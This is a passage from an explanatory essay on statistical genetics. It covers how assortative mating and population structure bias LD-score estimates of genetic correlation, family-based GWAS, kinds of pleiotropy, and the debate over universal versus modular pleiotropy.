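A variant's LD score, ℓ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. In a GWAS, a variant picks up the effects of all the variants it is in LD with, so variants with high LD scores tend to have larger z-scores. If two traits have correlated genetic effects, the product of a variant's two z-scores will also tend to increase with its LD score:

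Expected *z*₁*z*₂ = [√(*N*₁*N*₂) · *G* / *M*] · ℓ + *r*(P) · *N*(S) / √(*N*₁*N*₂)

- *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the variant's z-scores for the two traits.
- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of people in the two studies, and *N*(S) is the number who took part in both.
- *G* is the genetic covariance, and *M* is the number of variants.
- *r*(P) is the correlation between the measured traits among the people in both studies.

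The researcher regresses the product on ℓ. The slope gives the genetic covariance, and dividing it by the geometric mean of the two heritabilities gives the genetic correlation. The intercept estimates the effect of having the same people in both studies, because their shared non-genetic variation raises the product equally at every variant.

For example, suppose two studies each have 100,000 people and cover a million variants, and the genetic covariance is 0.1. The slope is 100,000 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, so the expected product is 1 higher at a variant with an LD score of 150 than at one with a score of 50. If both heritabilities are 0.4, the genetic correlation is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If 20,000 people took part in both studies and the two traits correlate at 0.3 among them, the intercept is 0.06.

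Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues estimated 276 genetic correlations among 24 traits, including −0.28 between body mass index (BMI) and years of education. Researchers often interpret such correlations as evidence of shared biology, which is reasonable under random mating because LD between distant loci disappears and their method allows for LD between neighbouring loci. But Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues listed assortative mating among the problems they had not investigated.

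### Why assortative mating inflates the estimate

When tall people marry educated people, carriers of a height allele also tend to carry education alleles on other chromosomes. A GWAS of education will then find a small association at the height variant, even though that variant doesn't affect education. Neighbouring variants show the same association in proportion to their LD with the height variant. The association therefore rises with LD score and contributes to the slope of LD score regression, where it looks like pleiotropy.

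In Border and colleagues' simulations, the LD score estimate was even higher than the real genetic correlation that assortative mating had created. The real correlation was 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three, while the LD score estimates were 0.21 and 0.44. Restricted maximum likelihood, which uses individual genotypes, was less biased, with estimates of 0.15 and 0.30.

The LD score estimate is nearly double the real genetic correlation because false effects at both traits' variants contribute to it. Suppose height and education have equal heritabilities, no shared loci and a real genetic correlation of *r*. Each height variant then has a false effect on education equal to *r* times its estimated effect on height, and each education variant has a false effect on height equal to *r* times its estimated effect on education. Together, the two sets of variants make the estimated covariance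 proportional to 2*r*. The false effects also add a little to each trait's estimated genetic variance, which becomes proportional to 1 + *r*². The estimated correlation is therefore 2*r*/(1 + *r*²), which is 0.22 for a real correlation of 0.11 and 0.45 for 0.24, close to the simulated values.

### Couples in Britain and Denmark

To find out how much this affects published estimates, Border and colleagues measured how closely partners matched across 20 traits in 40,697 couples from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and across six psychiatric diagnoses in 373,283 Danish couples. The correlations between partners accounted for 74% of the variation in LD score estimates of the genetic correlations, and for 68% among pairs of traits with genetic correlations below 0.30 in absolute value.

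This doesn't mean that assortative mating causes 74% of the average genetic correlation. If people choose partners by weight alone, and the same variants affect weight and waist size, one partner's weight will be correlated with the other's waist size. Pleiotropy then produces both the genetic correlation and the correlation between partners. Border and colleagues tested whether matching on one trait could explain partners' similarity in the other. This explanation fitted the data poorly, but pleiotropy could still contribute.

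In a second, more direct analysis, they simulated each pair of traits as if the two shared no variants, using heritabilities and partner correlations from real populations, and compared the LD score estimate with the published one. Among 132 pairs of UK Biobank traits, the simulated estimate averaged 25% of the published one. Among the psychiatric disorders, it averaged 29% after five generations.

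The share of the estimated correlation that assortative mating could explain varied widely between pairs of disorders. It was 83% for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia (95% interval 59% to 124%), but only 21% for anxiety disorders and major depression. The correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder was much too high for assortative mating alone to explain. Misdiagnosis can add to the bias. Simulations with 5% of diagnoses wrong and three generations of assortative mating nearly reproduced the published correlation between attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and major depression.

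Border and colleagues also looked for traces of past mating in the genome. A polygenic score adds up a person's alleles, weighted by their estimated effects on a trait. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* explains that under random mating, the number of risk alleles on odd-numbered chromosomes does not predict the number on even-numbered ones. Pleiotropy doesn't change this, because a variant on chromosome 1 doesn't influence which alleles a person carries on chromosome 2. In the UK Biobank, scores for one trait calculated from odd-numbered chromosomes did correlate with scores for another calculated from even-numbered chromosomes, and the correlations tended to be larger for traits on which partners matched more closely.

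The simulations assume that partners have matched equally closely for generations and that they match on the measured traits themselves. *Parental haplotype reconstruction in up to 440,209 UK and Estonian individuals* shows that these assumptions can be far from true. Partners' vitamin D levels had a correlation of 0.50, but their genetic resemblance implied a correlation of only 0.02, probably because couples come to share diets and habits by living together. Partners' years of schooling had a correlation of 0.46, but their genetic resemblance implied a correlation of 1.57. Since no correlation can exceed 1, partners must also resemble each other in something besides years of schooling, perhaps social background or ancestry.

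The size of the problem also depends on the trait. *Personality Genomics* reports little assortative mating for most major personality traits and doesn't consider it an important source of bias for them. In psychiatry, by contrast, *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports a median correlation between partners of 0.13 across different mental health conditions, close to the 0.14 within the same condition. The study suggests that this similarity across conditions may contribute to the "p-factor", a general factor that many researchers find behind psychiatric disorders. Pleiotropy could produce a general factor among Carey's four traits even though no locus affects all four, but assortative mating could produce one without any pleiotropy.

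### Population structure

Suppose half of a country's people live in the north and half in the south, and the two groups rarely intermarry. A height allele has a frequency of 0.7 in the north and 0.3 in the south, and so does an education allele on another chromosome. The alleles are independent within each region, so 0.49 of northern gametes and 0.09 of southern gametes carry both. Across the country, the share is 0.29. Both alleles have a national frequency of 0.5, so the share would be 0.25 if they were independent nationally. *D* is the difference, 0.04. *D* will stay at 0.04 as long as the regions remain separate and their allele frequencies don't change.

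Random drift makes some height alleles more common in the north and others in the south, so with many loci the LD terms tend to cancel in the genetic covariance. Environmental differences cause more trouble. If northerners have better schools and food, every allele more common in the north will seem to raise both education and height, whether or not it affects either.

GWAS researchers try to remove such associations by adjusting for principal components, which summarise the main patterns of ancestry in a sample, but this often isn't enough. *Estimation of direct and indirect polygenic effects and gene–environment interactions* paired unrelated UK Biobank participants who lived near each other and simulated children for them. Ordinary regression produced biased results for these children even after adjustment for principal components and location. The bias grew when the researchers also paired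 participants by education.

LD score regression corrects for population structure better than it does for assortative mating. Differences in allele frequency between geographic regions are almost unrelated to LD scores, so the false associations they cause mostly affect the intercept. The associations from assortative mating start at variants that affect a trait and spread to neighbouring variants, so they affect the slope.

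### Comparing children with their parents

Family-based GWAS deals with both sources by adding the parents' genotypes to the regression:

Trait = δ × child's genotype + α(F) × father's genotype + α(M) × mother's genotype + everything else

The coefficient δ is the direct effect of the child's own alleles. A parent with one plus and one minus allele passes on either with equal probability, regardless of where the family lives or whom the parent married. Chromosomes also segregate independently, so among children of the same parents, those who receive a height allele are no more likely to receive education alleles on other chromosomes. The parental coefficients absorb the associations due to assortative mating and population structure, along with any effects that parents' alleles have on children through the home environment.

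Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) applied this design to 34 traits in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, a preprint that combines data from 17 groups of participants. They inferred missing parental genotypes from relatives, then ran LD score regression on the direct effects and the ordinary GWAS effects estimated in the European participants.

The two estimates of genetic correlation differed significantly for 22 pairs of traits. The ordinary estimate for education and BMI was −0.288, almost the same as Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues' figure. The family-based estimate was −0.068, with a standard error of 0.045, so it is compatible with no correlation. Most of BMI's correlations with other traits hardly changed, which suggests that they don't depend on LD between distant loci.

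The study also supports Border and colleagues' explanation, though it isn't fully independent because Border is one of its authors. Correlations between partners accounted for 41% of the variation in the ordinary genetic correlations, but only 15% of the variation in the family-based ones. Some relationship should remain in the family-based correlations, since pleiotropy makes partners similar across traits when they match on just one. However, correlations between partners accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in the differences between the two estimates. Assortative mating is therefore one cause of the inflation, but other causes, such as parents' influence through the home, may be at least as important.

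Tan and colleagues found that, even after adjustment for principal components, 11% of the genome-wide variance in GWAS effects on height was unrelated to the direct effects. The share was 48% for education and 59% for depressive symptoms. Uncorrected population structure was probably the main reason. When the researchers compared the direct and GWAS effects with LD score regression, most of the correlations were close to 1, so the method had apparently removed much of this problem.

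The main weakness of the family design is its low precision. Only half of the genetic variation in a randomly mating population lies within families, and few studies have genotyped enough relatives. Tan and colleagues' effective sample sizes were in the tens or hundreds of thousands, compared with millions in the largest ordinary GWAS. Their main analysis covered 30 traits, which form 435 possible pairs, and many real differences may have been too small to detect. The results also may not apply to all populations. In a Chinese sample, the family data gave higher heritabilities than the ordinary data for height, BMI and education, the opposite of what we would expect from assortative mating. Biased recruitment is one possible reason.

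According to *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026), family-based estimates of direct effects tend to be robust to assortative mating and population structure, but estimates of parents' indirect effects can still reflect both. Closely linked variants are also usually inherited together, so a correlation found in family data may still come from separate, nearby variants.

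### When markers stand in for causal variants

Another problem would exist even in a population that had always mated at random, because most GWAS measure only a selection of variants, called markers, and rely on LD between these and the unmeasured causal variants. Gianola, de los Campos and colleagues (2015) argue in *Do Molecular Markers Inform About Pleiotropy?* that a correlation computed from markers can therefore appear where there is no genetic correlation, or be absent where there is one.

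A marker can produce a false genetic correlation between two traits. Suppose one locus affects only trait 1 and another affects only trait 2, with no LD between them, so the true genetic correlation is zero. Suppose also that the only marker in the region has a correlation of 0.5 with each locus, which is possible even though the loci are uncorrelated with each other. The marker then predicts part of the genetic value of both traits. Because both predictions depend on the same single marker, the correlation computed from it is 1.

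The opposite error occurs when the markers miss the shared variants. Suppose one pleiotropic locus accounts for half of the genetic variance in each trait and affects both traits in the same direction. Separate, independent loci account for the rest, so the genetic correlation is 0.5. If the markers are in LD with the separate loci but not with the pleiotropic one, perhaps because its variant is rare, the correlation computed from the markers is zero.

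With thousands of loci and dense markers, errors like the first should partly cancel, because the false products will be positive in some regions and negative in others. Errors from missing variants are harder to dismiss. Tan and colleagues, for example, analysed only variants whose rarer allele had a frequency above 1%, so their correlations reveal little about rare variants. Genotyping more individuals at the same markers would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Sequencing whole genomes would let researchers measure many of the missing variants directly.

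## What remains to be settled once linkage disequilibrium is excluded

Hanemian and colleagues traced three traits of thale cress to a single DNA letter, so LD cannot explain why those traits change together. But the researchers could not tell whether the gene affects each trait separately or changes one trait, which then alters the others. Geneticists have argued about this distinction since the 1930s, and they also disagree about what counts as one gene, one trait or one effect.

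### Separate effects and chains of effects

The German geneticist Ludwig Plate coined the word "pleiotropy" in 1910 for a hereditary unit that affects several traits. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) describes the first attempts to divide the concept. In 1938 Hans Grüneberg called pleiotropy genuine if one locus makes several products, and spurious if it makes a single product that has several uses or sets off a chain of events. In 1961 Hadorn instead distinguished mosaic pleiotropy, in which a locus affects several traits separately, from relational pleiotropy, in which it starts a chain where one effect leads to the next. Geneticists now usually call these horizontal and vertical pleiotropy, respectively.

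In horizontal pleiotropy, a gene affects each trait separately. Mutations that cut short the human protein αB-crystallin, for example, are associated with both cataracts and a disease of the heart muscle, because the protein does apparently unrelated jobs in the eye and the heart. Replacing a clouded lens therefore does nothing for the heart. The sickle-cell mutation is an example of vertical pleiotropy, in which one effect causes the next. It makes haemoglobin clump together after releasing its oxygen, the clumps bend red blood cells into a sickle shape, and the bent cells block small vessels and starve organs of blood. A treatment that stopped the clumping would also prevent these later effects.

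Grüneberg's categories don't match the modern ones. αB-crystallin is one product with two uses, so he would have called its pleiotropy spurious, although in modern terms it is horizontal. Geneticists today accept all of these cases as real pleiotropy.

Phenylketonuria is harder to classify. People with it lack a working liver enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into tyrosine. Phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the insulation of nerve fibres in the brain, and the disease also changes skin pigmentation. Hodgkin (1998), in *Seven types of pleiotropy*, calls this "secondary pleiotropy", roughly Hadorn's relational kind. For phenylalanine level and brain function, the pleiotropy is clearly vertical. But brain damage and pigmentation don't affect each other, so those two effects branch from a common cause. Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Extent and context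 dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, also count the pleiotropy between these two traits as vertical, because a shared factor influences both. On a stricter definition, in which one trait must affect the other, it is horizontal. The label therefore applies to a variant and a particular pair of traits, and it can change when someone discovers or measures an intermediate step.

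### Functions, traits and fitness

Paaby and Rockman, in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, distinguish three meanings of the word. Molecular gene pleiotropy is the number of functions a gene has, such as the reactions its protein catalyses. Developmental pleiotropy is the number of traits that a mutation changes. Selectional pleiotropy is the number of components of fitness that a mutation affects, such as survival and fertility, or success in two environments. The same case can score high on one count and low on another:

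| Case | Functions of the gene | Traits changed | Components of fitness affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a gene with two functions, when other genes can take over both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A mutation that disables only one of a gene's two functions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A mutation in a gene with one function that changes both seed size and leaf shape | 1 | 2 | depends on selection |
| A mutation that alters how much of a transporter protein a yeast cell makes, which helps in one environment and harms in another | 1 | 1 | 2 |

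When Jianzhi Zhang and Günter Wagner objected to dividing pleiotropy into three kinds, Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *Pleiotropy*, conceded that they could as well have described one kind in three contexts. Their main concern was that biologists use data from one context to test a theory about another. For example, mutations that kill embryos can cause quite different defects before death, so their developmental pleiotropy differs, but their effect on fitness is always the same.

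The formula for genetic covariance uses the second meaning. Its *a* and *b* are the effects of one variant on two measured traits, regardless of the gene's functions or how the traits affect fitness.

### Two variants in one gene, one variant in two genes, and two arms

Suppose one mutation in a gene changes only height and another in the same gene changes only flowering time. The gene is then pleiotropic even though neither mutation is. If the two mutations tend to occur together in a population, the resulting correlation between the traits is due to LD, even though both mutations lie in one gene. Many human geneticists would still call this pleiotropy. *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits* describes a category called "biological pleiotropy", which covers both a single variant that affects different traits and separate variants in the same gene or regulatory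 unit that each affect a different trait.

Recombination hardly ever separates variants that are very close together. In humans, 1 cM corresponds very roughly to a million DNA letters, so two variants 1,000 letters apart have a *c* of about 0.00001, and *D* between them takes about 70,000 generations to halve. A breeder can treat them as one variant, but someone who wants to edit the genome has to consider them separately.

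The reverse case is a single mutation that alters two genes. The human genes for the red-sensitive and green-sensitive pigments of the eye lie next to each other on the X chromosome and share a control region. If that region fails, both pigments can be missing. In fruit flies, most mutations of the gene *claret* change only eye colour, but some also make chromosomes separate wrongly when eggs form. Geneticists who isolated the gene found that the mutations with both effects were small deletions that also damaged the neighbouring gene. Hodgkin calls such cases "artefactual pleiotropy". Paaby and Rockman count them as authentic, because one mutation does change two traits.

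Paaby and Rockman's view is better for explaining a genetic correlation. Recombination can't separate the two effects of a deletion, so the deletion contributes to the pleiotropy term of the covariance. Hodgkin's view is more useful for predicting what other mutations could do. Since most *claret* mutations leave chromosome separation intact, a population can change its eye colour without disrupting chromosome separation as the deletion does.

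Traits are no easier to count than genes. Whether a mutation that lengthens both arms affects one trait or two depends on whether the left and right arm are separate traits. Zhang notes that researchers generally count every trait they measured, except for pairs with a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, such as a tree's height and twice its height. By that rule, the two arms are two traits. *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships* mentions a stricter definition by Richard Lewontin and Günter Wagner, who treated traits as units that can evolve almost independently. The two arms would then be one trait, unless some variants lengthen one arm without the other. This definition is sensible, but geneticists using it must know which traits variants can change separately before they can decide whether a variant is pleiotropic.

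The number of traits a mutation affects can also depend on how the researcher describes the same measurements. Suppose one mutation makes arms and legs 5% longer, and another makes only the arms 5% longer. A researcher who records arm length and leg length will find that the first mutation affects two traits and the second affects one. A researcher who records total limb length and the ratio of arm to leg will find the opposite, because the first mutation changes only the total while the second changes both.

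Researchers can still test for LD despite these issues, because they choose the two traits in advance and only have to find out whether the same variant changes both. But the issues matter a great deal for saying how many traits a typical mutation affects.

### Changing one variant and nothing else

The direct test is to change one variant in an otherwise identical genome and measure both traits. LD can't produce a false result because the groups with and without the change differ nowhere else. Hanemian and colleagues did this with the DNA letter in *FLM*.

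Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues ran a coarser version in yeast. They mapped QTLs for cell size and shape in the descendants of an earlier cross between a strain from soil near an oak tree and a strain from a wine barrel. To test a candidate gene, they replaced it in one parent strain with a marker gene, then replaced the marker with the other parent's version of the candidate. Swapping *HOF1* changed many features in both strains. Swapping *PXL1* also changed many, but only the oak version had a strong effect. A third gene, *RAS1*, had no significant effect on most features, so the cause of a QTL associated with 64 features remained unknown. Each swapped piece contained a whole gene and a short stretch on either side, so the experiment can't rule out that two variants within one gene affect different features.

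Even when an edit changes a single DNA letter, failing to find an effect on the second trait is weak evidence that there is none. Zhang calculates that if a 1% change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1%, and the effective population size is a million, natural selection can act on a mutation that changes the trait by only 0.001%. If the trait's standard deviation is 5% of its mean, an experimenter would need about 390 million individuals of each genotype for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. This is one reason geneticists still argue about whether every mutation affects every trait.

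A clear positive result may also hold only for the genome and conditions of the experiment. Zhang cites yeast mutations that affect growth rate and final population size in the same direction in one growth medium and in opposite directions in another. The title of a 2024 study, *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, makes a similar claim about evolutionary time. Knockout results also may not apply to natural variants, because a knockout abolishes everything a gene does, while a natural variant may disturb only part of it.

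The direct test also doesn't explain a whole genetic correlation. Suppose an edited variant has a frequency of 0.01 and raises each of two traits by 0.2 standard deviations. It contributes 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.0008, to the genetic covariance. If the total genetic covariance is 0.25, the variant accounts for 0.3% of it, and much of the rest could still be due to LD between other variants.

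### Holding the first trait constant

If a mutation raises the risk of hypertension and also shortens life, the second effect may follow from the first. Zhang's test compares people with and without the mutation who have similar blood pressure. If their life spans no longer differ, the pleiotropy is vertical. If they differ as much as before, it is horizontal. If the difference shrinks but remains, the mutation shortens life partly through blood pressure and partly in some other way.

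Let the mutation change blood pressure by *a*, let each unit of blood pressure change life span by *m*, and let *d* be the mutation's effect on life span by all other routes. Then

Total effect on life span = *am* + *d*

Holding blood pressure constant removes *am* and leaves *d*. For example, if a mutation raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg, each mmHg shortens life by 0.1 years, and *d* is zero, the mutation shortens life by one year. If it also shortens life by a year through another route, the total is two years, and comparing carriers with non-carriers at equal blood pressure leaves a difference of one year.

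The test can fail when something else affects both traits. Suppose the mutation acts only through blood pressure, so *d* is zero. Suppose also that half of all people have a poor diet, which raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg and shortens life by three years in other ways. Among people with a reading of 150, the mutation explains part of the carriers' high reading, so fewer carriers than non-carriers have a poor diet. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg within each group, a regression that holds blood pressure constant will indicate that the mutation *lengthens* life by about four months, and a researcher would wrongly report horizontal pleiotropy.

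Assigning the mutation at random, as an experimenter can with mice, doesn't solve this problem. Carriers and non-carriers then have equally good diets overall, but not when those with the same blood pressure are compared. Raising all the mice on one diet would help, provided nothing else affects both traits.

Measurement error can also make purely vertical pleiotropy look like a mixture of vertical and horizontal pleiotropy. If 40% of the variation in readings within each group is error, carriers and non-carriers with the same reading still differ, on average, in their real blood pressure. In the example without the diet, 0.4 of the one-year difference would therefore remain after the adjustment. An experimenter could avoid sorting people by their readings by using a drug to lower the carriers' blood pressure to that of the non-carriers. The experimenter would then have to assume that the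 drug affects life span only through blood pressure, instead of assuming this of the mutation.

Mendelian randomization relies on this assumption too. To test whether blood pressure affects life span, researchers divide a variant's effect on life span by its effect on blood pressure. Because parents pass on their alleles at random, diet and wealth should bias this comparison less than a direct comparison of people with high and low blood pressure. The ratio is (*am* + *d*)/*a*, or *m* + *d*/*a*, so it equals the true effect *m* only if *d* is zero. Suppose a variant raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg and thereby shortens life by 0.2 years. The ratio is correctly 0.1 years per mmHg. If the variant also shortens life by 0.3 years through another route, the ratio is 0.25, two and a half times the true effect. The method therefore needs vertical pleiotropy and fails when there is horizontal pleiotropy.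 *Horizontal vs Vertical pleiotropy* explains that researchers in this field use "horizontal pleiotropy" mainly for variants that are unsuitable because they affect the outcome by an independent route. Combining many variants helps if their values of *d*/*a* average out to zero, but not if most of them err in the same direction. A variant in LD with a neighbour that affects life span causes the same error, even if the variant isn't pleiotropic.

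### Correlations among cells with the same genome

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two kinds of pleiotropy without deciding in advance which traits are independent. If one trait influences another, or both depend on a shared factor, the traits should be correlated even among genetically identical individuals. If only genetic differences make them vary together, they should be correlated among strains but not within a strain.

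The researchers measured 167 traits in 374 strains descended from the oak and wine parents, using photographs of about 800 cells per strain. For each of 5,645 pairs of traits, they compared the within-strain correlation, calculated across cells that share a genome, with the between-strain correlation, calculated from the strains' averages.

Most pairs of traits were only weakly correlated within strains. The median absolute correlation was below 0.1, and 74% of pairs were below 0.2. Of the pairs above 0.2, 75% shared at least one QTL, compared with 36% of the pairs below it. Traits that vary together without genetic differences are thus more likely to share a QTL, as vertical pleiotropy predicts.

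The between-strain correlation was significantly higher than the within-strain one in about a quarter of all pairs, and in 43% of the pairs that shared a QTL. The researchers took this as a sign of horizontal pleiotropy after checking whether cell division could explain it. For instance, large cells tend to have a wide neck between mother and bud, but every neck starts out narrow. The correlation between the two traits was therefore only 0.15 within strains, against 0.40 between strains. Sorting the cells into 48 stages of division raised the within-strain correlation for this pair close to the between-strain value. But of the 1,389 pairs with a higher between-strain correlation, sorting didn't narrow the gap at all in 689 and narrowed it by at most 5% in another 193.

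They then divided the strains by which parent's allele each carried at a QTL. This tended to lower the between-strain correlation for pairs of traits that the QTL affected, but not for other pairs, so the QTLs seem to create part of the correlation.

LD could also produce this pattern, because two neighbouring variants, one for each trait, would raise the between-strain correlation and leave the within-strain one unchanged. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues usually treated QTLs as separate only if they were more than 5 cM apart, a distance that holds about eight yeast genes. After one round of recombination, alleles 5 cM apart still have a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but point out that LD can't explain cases in which two traits were strongly correlated among strains with the oak allele and only weakly among strains with the wine allele, because strains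 within each group don't differ at that QTL. In those cases, the allele seems to change how other genetic differences affect the two traits.

Mutations and drugs can also change the within-strain correlations, so a correlation among clonal cells is not a fixed property of the organism. The team examined 94 lines that had each gathered a few random mutations under weak selection, with an average of four single-letter changes per line. For some pairs of traits, a line's correlation was more than four standard deviations from the average. With 3,731 pairs in 94 lines, chance would produce about 20 such outliers if the correlations were normally distributed, so the lines that stood out for many pairs are better evidence than any single outlier. A drug that blocks the protein Hsp90 also altered the correlations, and higher doses altered them more.

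Zhang objects to the method itself. He argues that to tell horizontal from vertical pleiotropy, researchers need to know how a mutation's effects on two traits are related, which is different from how the traits themselves are related. A mutation could act separately on two traits that also influence each other.

Suppose, for example, that a cell's size influences the size of its nucleus, but chance also affects the nucleus, so the two sizes have a correlation of only 0.3 among clonal cells. Suppose also that every relevant mutation affects the nucleus only by changing cell size. Averaging over 800 cells per strain removes most of the chance variation, so if genetic differences account for 15% of the variation in cell size, the correlation between strain averages will be about 0.96. That is far higher than the within-strain correlation, although all the pleiotropy is vertical. Geiler-Samerotte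 and colleagues tested for noise by assigning cells to strains at random, and the two correlations no longer differed. But random groups have no genetic differences for averaging to reveal, so this test can't detect the problem.

Comparing slopes would be safer than comparing correlations, because random variation in the nucleus lowers the correlation but not the slope. If a mutation affects the nucleus only through cell size, the ratio of its effect on the nucleus to its effect on cell size should equal the slope among clonal cells. A separate effect *d* on the nucleus would shift this ratio by *d*/*a*, where *a* is the effect on cell size, as in Mendelian randomization. The slope among clonal cells would be misleading if something else, such as the stage of division, affected both traits, so the researchers would have to sort the cells by stage first.

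## The dispute over universal pleiotropy

One of the yeast QTLs that Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues mapped was associated with 64 of the 167 traits they measured. It may have no effect on the other 103 traits, or its effects on them may be too weak for the experiment to detect. Some geneticists think such undetected effects always exist because every mutation affects every trait, a hypothesis called universal pleiotropy. Its main rival is modular pleiotropy, the hypothesis that mutations mostly affect traits within one related group and not the others.

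### A strong claim and two weaker ones

Paaby and Rockman find the clearest statement of the strong claim in a 1981 paper by Kacser and Burns on the enzymes that control metabolism. In their theory, a coefficient measures how much a change in one enzyme alters the flow through a given pathway. For an enzyme far from the pathway, the coefficient is tiny but not zero. Kacser and Burns concluded that a mutation can seem to have no effect on a trait even though, in principle, "variation anywhere in the genome affects every character".

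Competition for the cell's shared machinery leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a gene occupies 0.01% of a cell's ribosomes, which build its proteins, and a mutation doubles that share. If the number of ribosomes is fixed, the cell will make about 0.01% less of every other protein. Nobody could measure such a change in most traits, and critics consider it biologically meaningless. Paaby and Rockman accept that the strong claim may be true but unimportant.

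Neither Sewall Wright nor R. A. Fisher went as far as the claim that geneticists often attribute to them. In 1968 Wright described universal pleiotropy as the principle that each gene replacement affects "many characters", and elsewhere he wrote of "almost universal pleiotropy". Fisher's version comes from his 1930 mathematical model of adaptation and concerns fitness more than measurable traits.

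### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Another point represents the best combination of trait values, and organisms closer to it have higher fitness. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction. A random direction is almost never exactly at right angles to any axis, so a mutation almost always changes every trait at least a little.

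Let *z* be the organism's distance from the optimum, *r* the length of the mutation's step, and θ the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum. After the mutation, the squared distance is

*z*² − 2*zr* cos θ + *r*²

The mutation is beneficial if this is less than *z*², which requires cos θ to be greater than *r*/2*z*. With *n* traits, the cosine of a random angle averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. For large *n* it is approximately normal, so

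Chance that a mutation is beneficial ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The more traits there are, the closer a random step comes to being at right angles to the direction of the optimum, and the more likely it is to do harm.

Beneficial mutations also help less when there are many traits, and a mutation with a small advantage is more likely to disappear by chance. The table gives the results for steps one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum, assuming that fitness falls in proportion to the square of that distance and that a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading is proportional to its advantage.

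| Number of traits | Share of mutations that are beneficial | Average reduction in squared distance, beneficial mutations only | Rate of adaptation, relative to 25 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 5.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | 2.1% | 0.09 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.002 |

In 2000 Allen Orr used Fisher's model to show that the rate of adaptation falls steeply as the number of traits rises. Geneticists call this the cost of complexity. If it applied to real organisms, mammals would adapt far more slowly than yeast, other things being equal.

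The result depends on what the dimensions represent. Paaby and Rockman point out that Fisher's axes are independent directions in which selection acts, measured in units of fitness, so hundreds of body measurements may correspond to only a few axes. Estimates from data on worms, flies and cows give about two axes. With two dimensions, 47% of the mutations in the example would be beneficial, and complexity would hinder adaptation very little. Fisher's model therefore supports the view that mutations usually affect several aspects of fitness, but it doesn't show how many measurable traits they affect.

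### Counting the traits

Since about 2005, geneticists have been able to measure many traits in many mutants or map many traits at once. Zhang (Jianzhi Zhang) reviewed the resulting counts:

| Mutations or loci | Traits examined | Median number affected | Share of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse QTLs, skeleton | 70 | 6 | 8.6% |
| Stickleback QTLs, body shape | 54 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Thale cress variants, ecological traits | 144 | 1 | 0.7% |
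| Human genes, GWAS traits | 558 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Human single-letter variants, GWAS traits | 558 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Yeast gene deletions, cell shape | 279 | 7 | 2.5% |
| Yeast gene deletions, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Nematode genes switched off, early embryo | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| Mouse genes knocked out, anatomy and physiology | 308 | 6 | 2% |

The distributions are roughly L-shaped, since many genes affect a few traits and a few genes affect many. The human medians exclude genes and variants with no significant association. At the high end, *TNXB* and *ATF6B* were each associated with 123 of the 558 human traits. The two genes are neighbours in a part of chromosome 6 known for strong LD, so some of their associations may be due to other genes nearby.

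The QTL and GWAS rows count statistical pleiotropy. LD can inflate these counts, especially when the map is coarse, as it was for the mice (471 markers) and the sticklebacks (248 markers). Small samples lower the counts because they miss weak associations. The samples included 372 sticklebacks and 1,040 mice, whereas the human studies each had more than 50,000 participants.

Deletions and knockouts avoid the problem of LD. In *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) analysed data from such experiments in yeast, nematodes and mice. To test for modularity, they built networks linking each gene to every trait it affected, then rewired the links at random while keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait. The links in the real networks were more clustered into groups of genes and traits than those in the rewired networks, by dozens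 of standard deviations.

If a mutation typically affects a few per cent of traits, Orr's cost of complexity shrinks, because *n* in the model becomes the number of traits the mutation affects. But the cost remains if mutations affect the same percentage of traits in simple and complex organisms.

### When pleiotropy speeds up adaptation

Orr also assumed that a mutation's total effect, the length of its step, doesn't depend on how many traits it affects. A mutation that affects 16 times as many traits would then affect each of them a quarter as much. If the step's length is proportional to *n*^β, where *n* is the number of traits affected, Orr's assumption means that β is zero. β would be 0.5 if the effect on each trait stayed the same however many traits the mutation affected.

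For small steps, the average gain from a beneficial mutation is proportional to *r*/√*n*, and so is its chance of spreading. The rate of adaptation is therefore proportional to *r*²/*n*, or *n*^(2β − 1). If β is zero, doubling the number of traits halves the rate. If β is 0.5, the rate hardly changes at first as traits are added. If β is above 0.5, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy, because the rate rises until the steps become so long that most overshoot the optimum, and then it falls.

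Wang and colleagues estimated β at 0.60 for cell shape in yeast, and a later study estimated it at 0.72 for ecological traits in thale cress. At 0.60, a mutation that affects 16 times as many traits also affects each one about 1.3 times as strongly. The thale cress study found the strongest signs of positive selection on variants that affected an intermediate number of traits, as this version of the model predicts. Zhang therefore argues that complexity hinders adaptation much less than Orr thought and may even help it. But his argument depends on the trait counts, which are right only if the traits without a significant effect are really unaffected.

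### The same counts from a universal model

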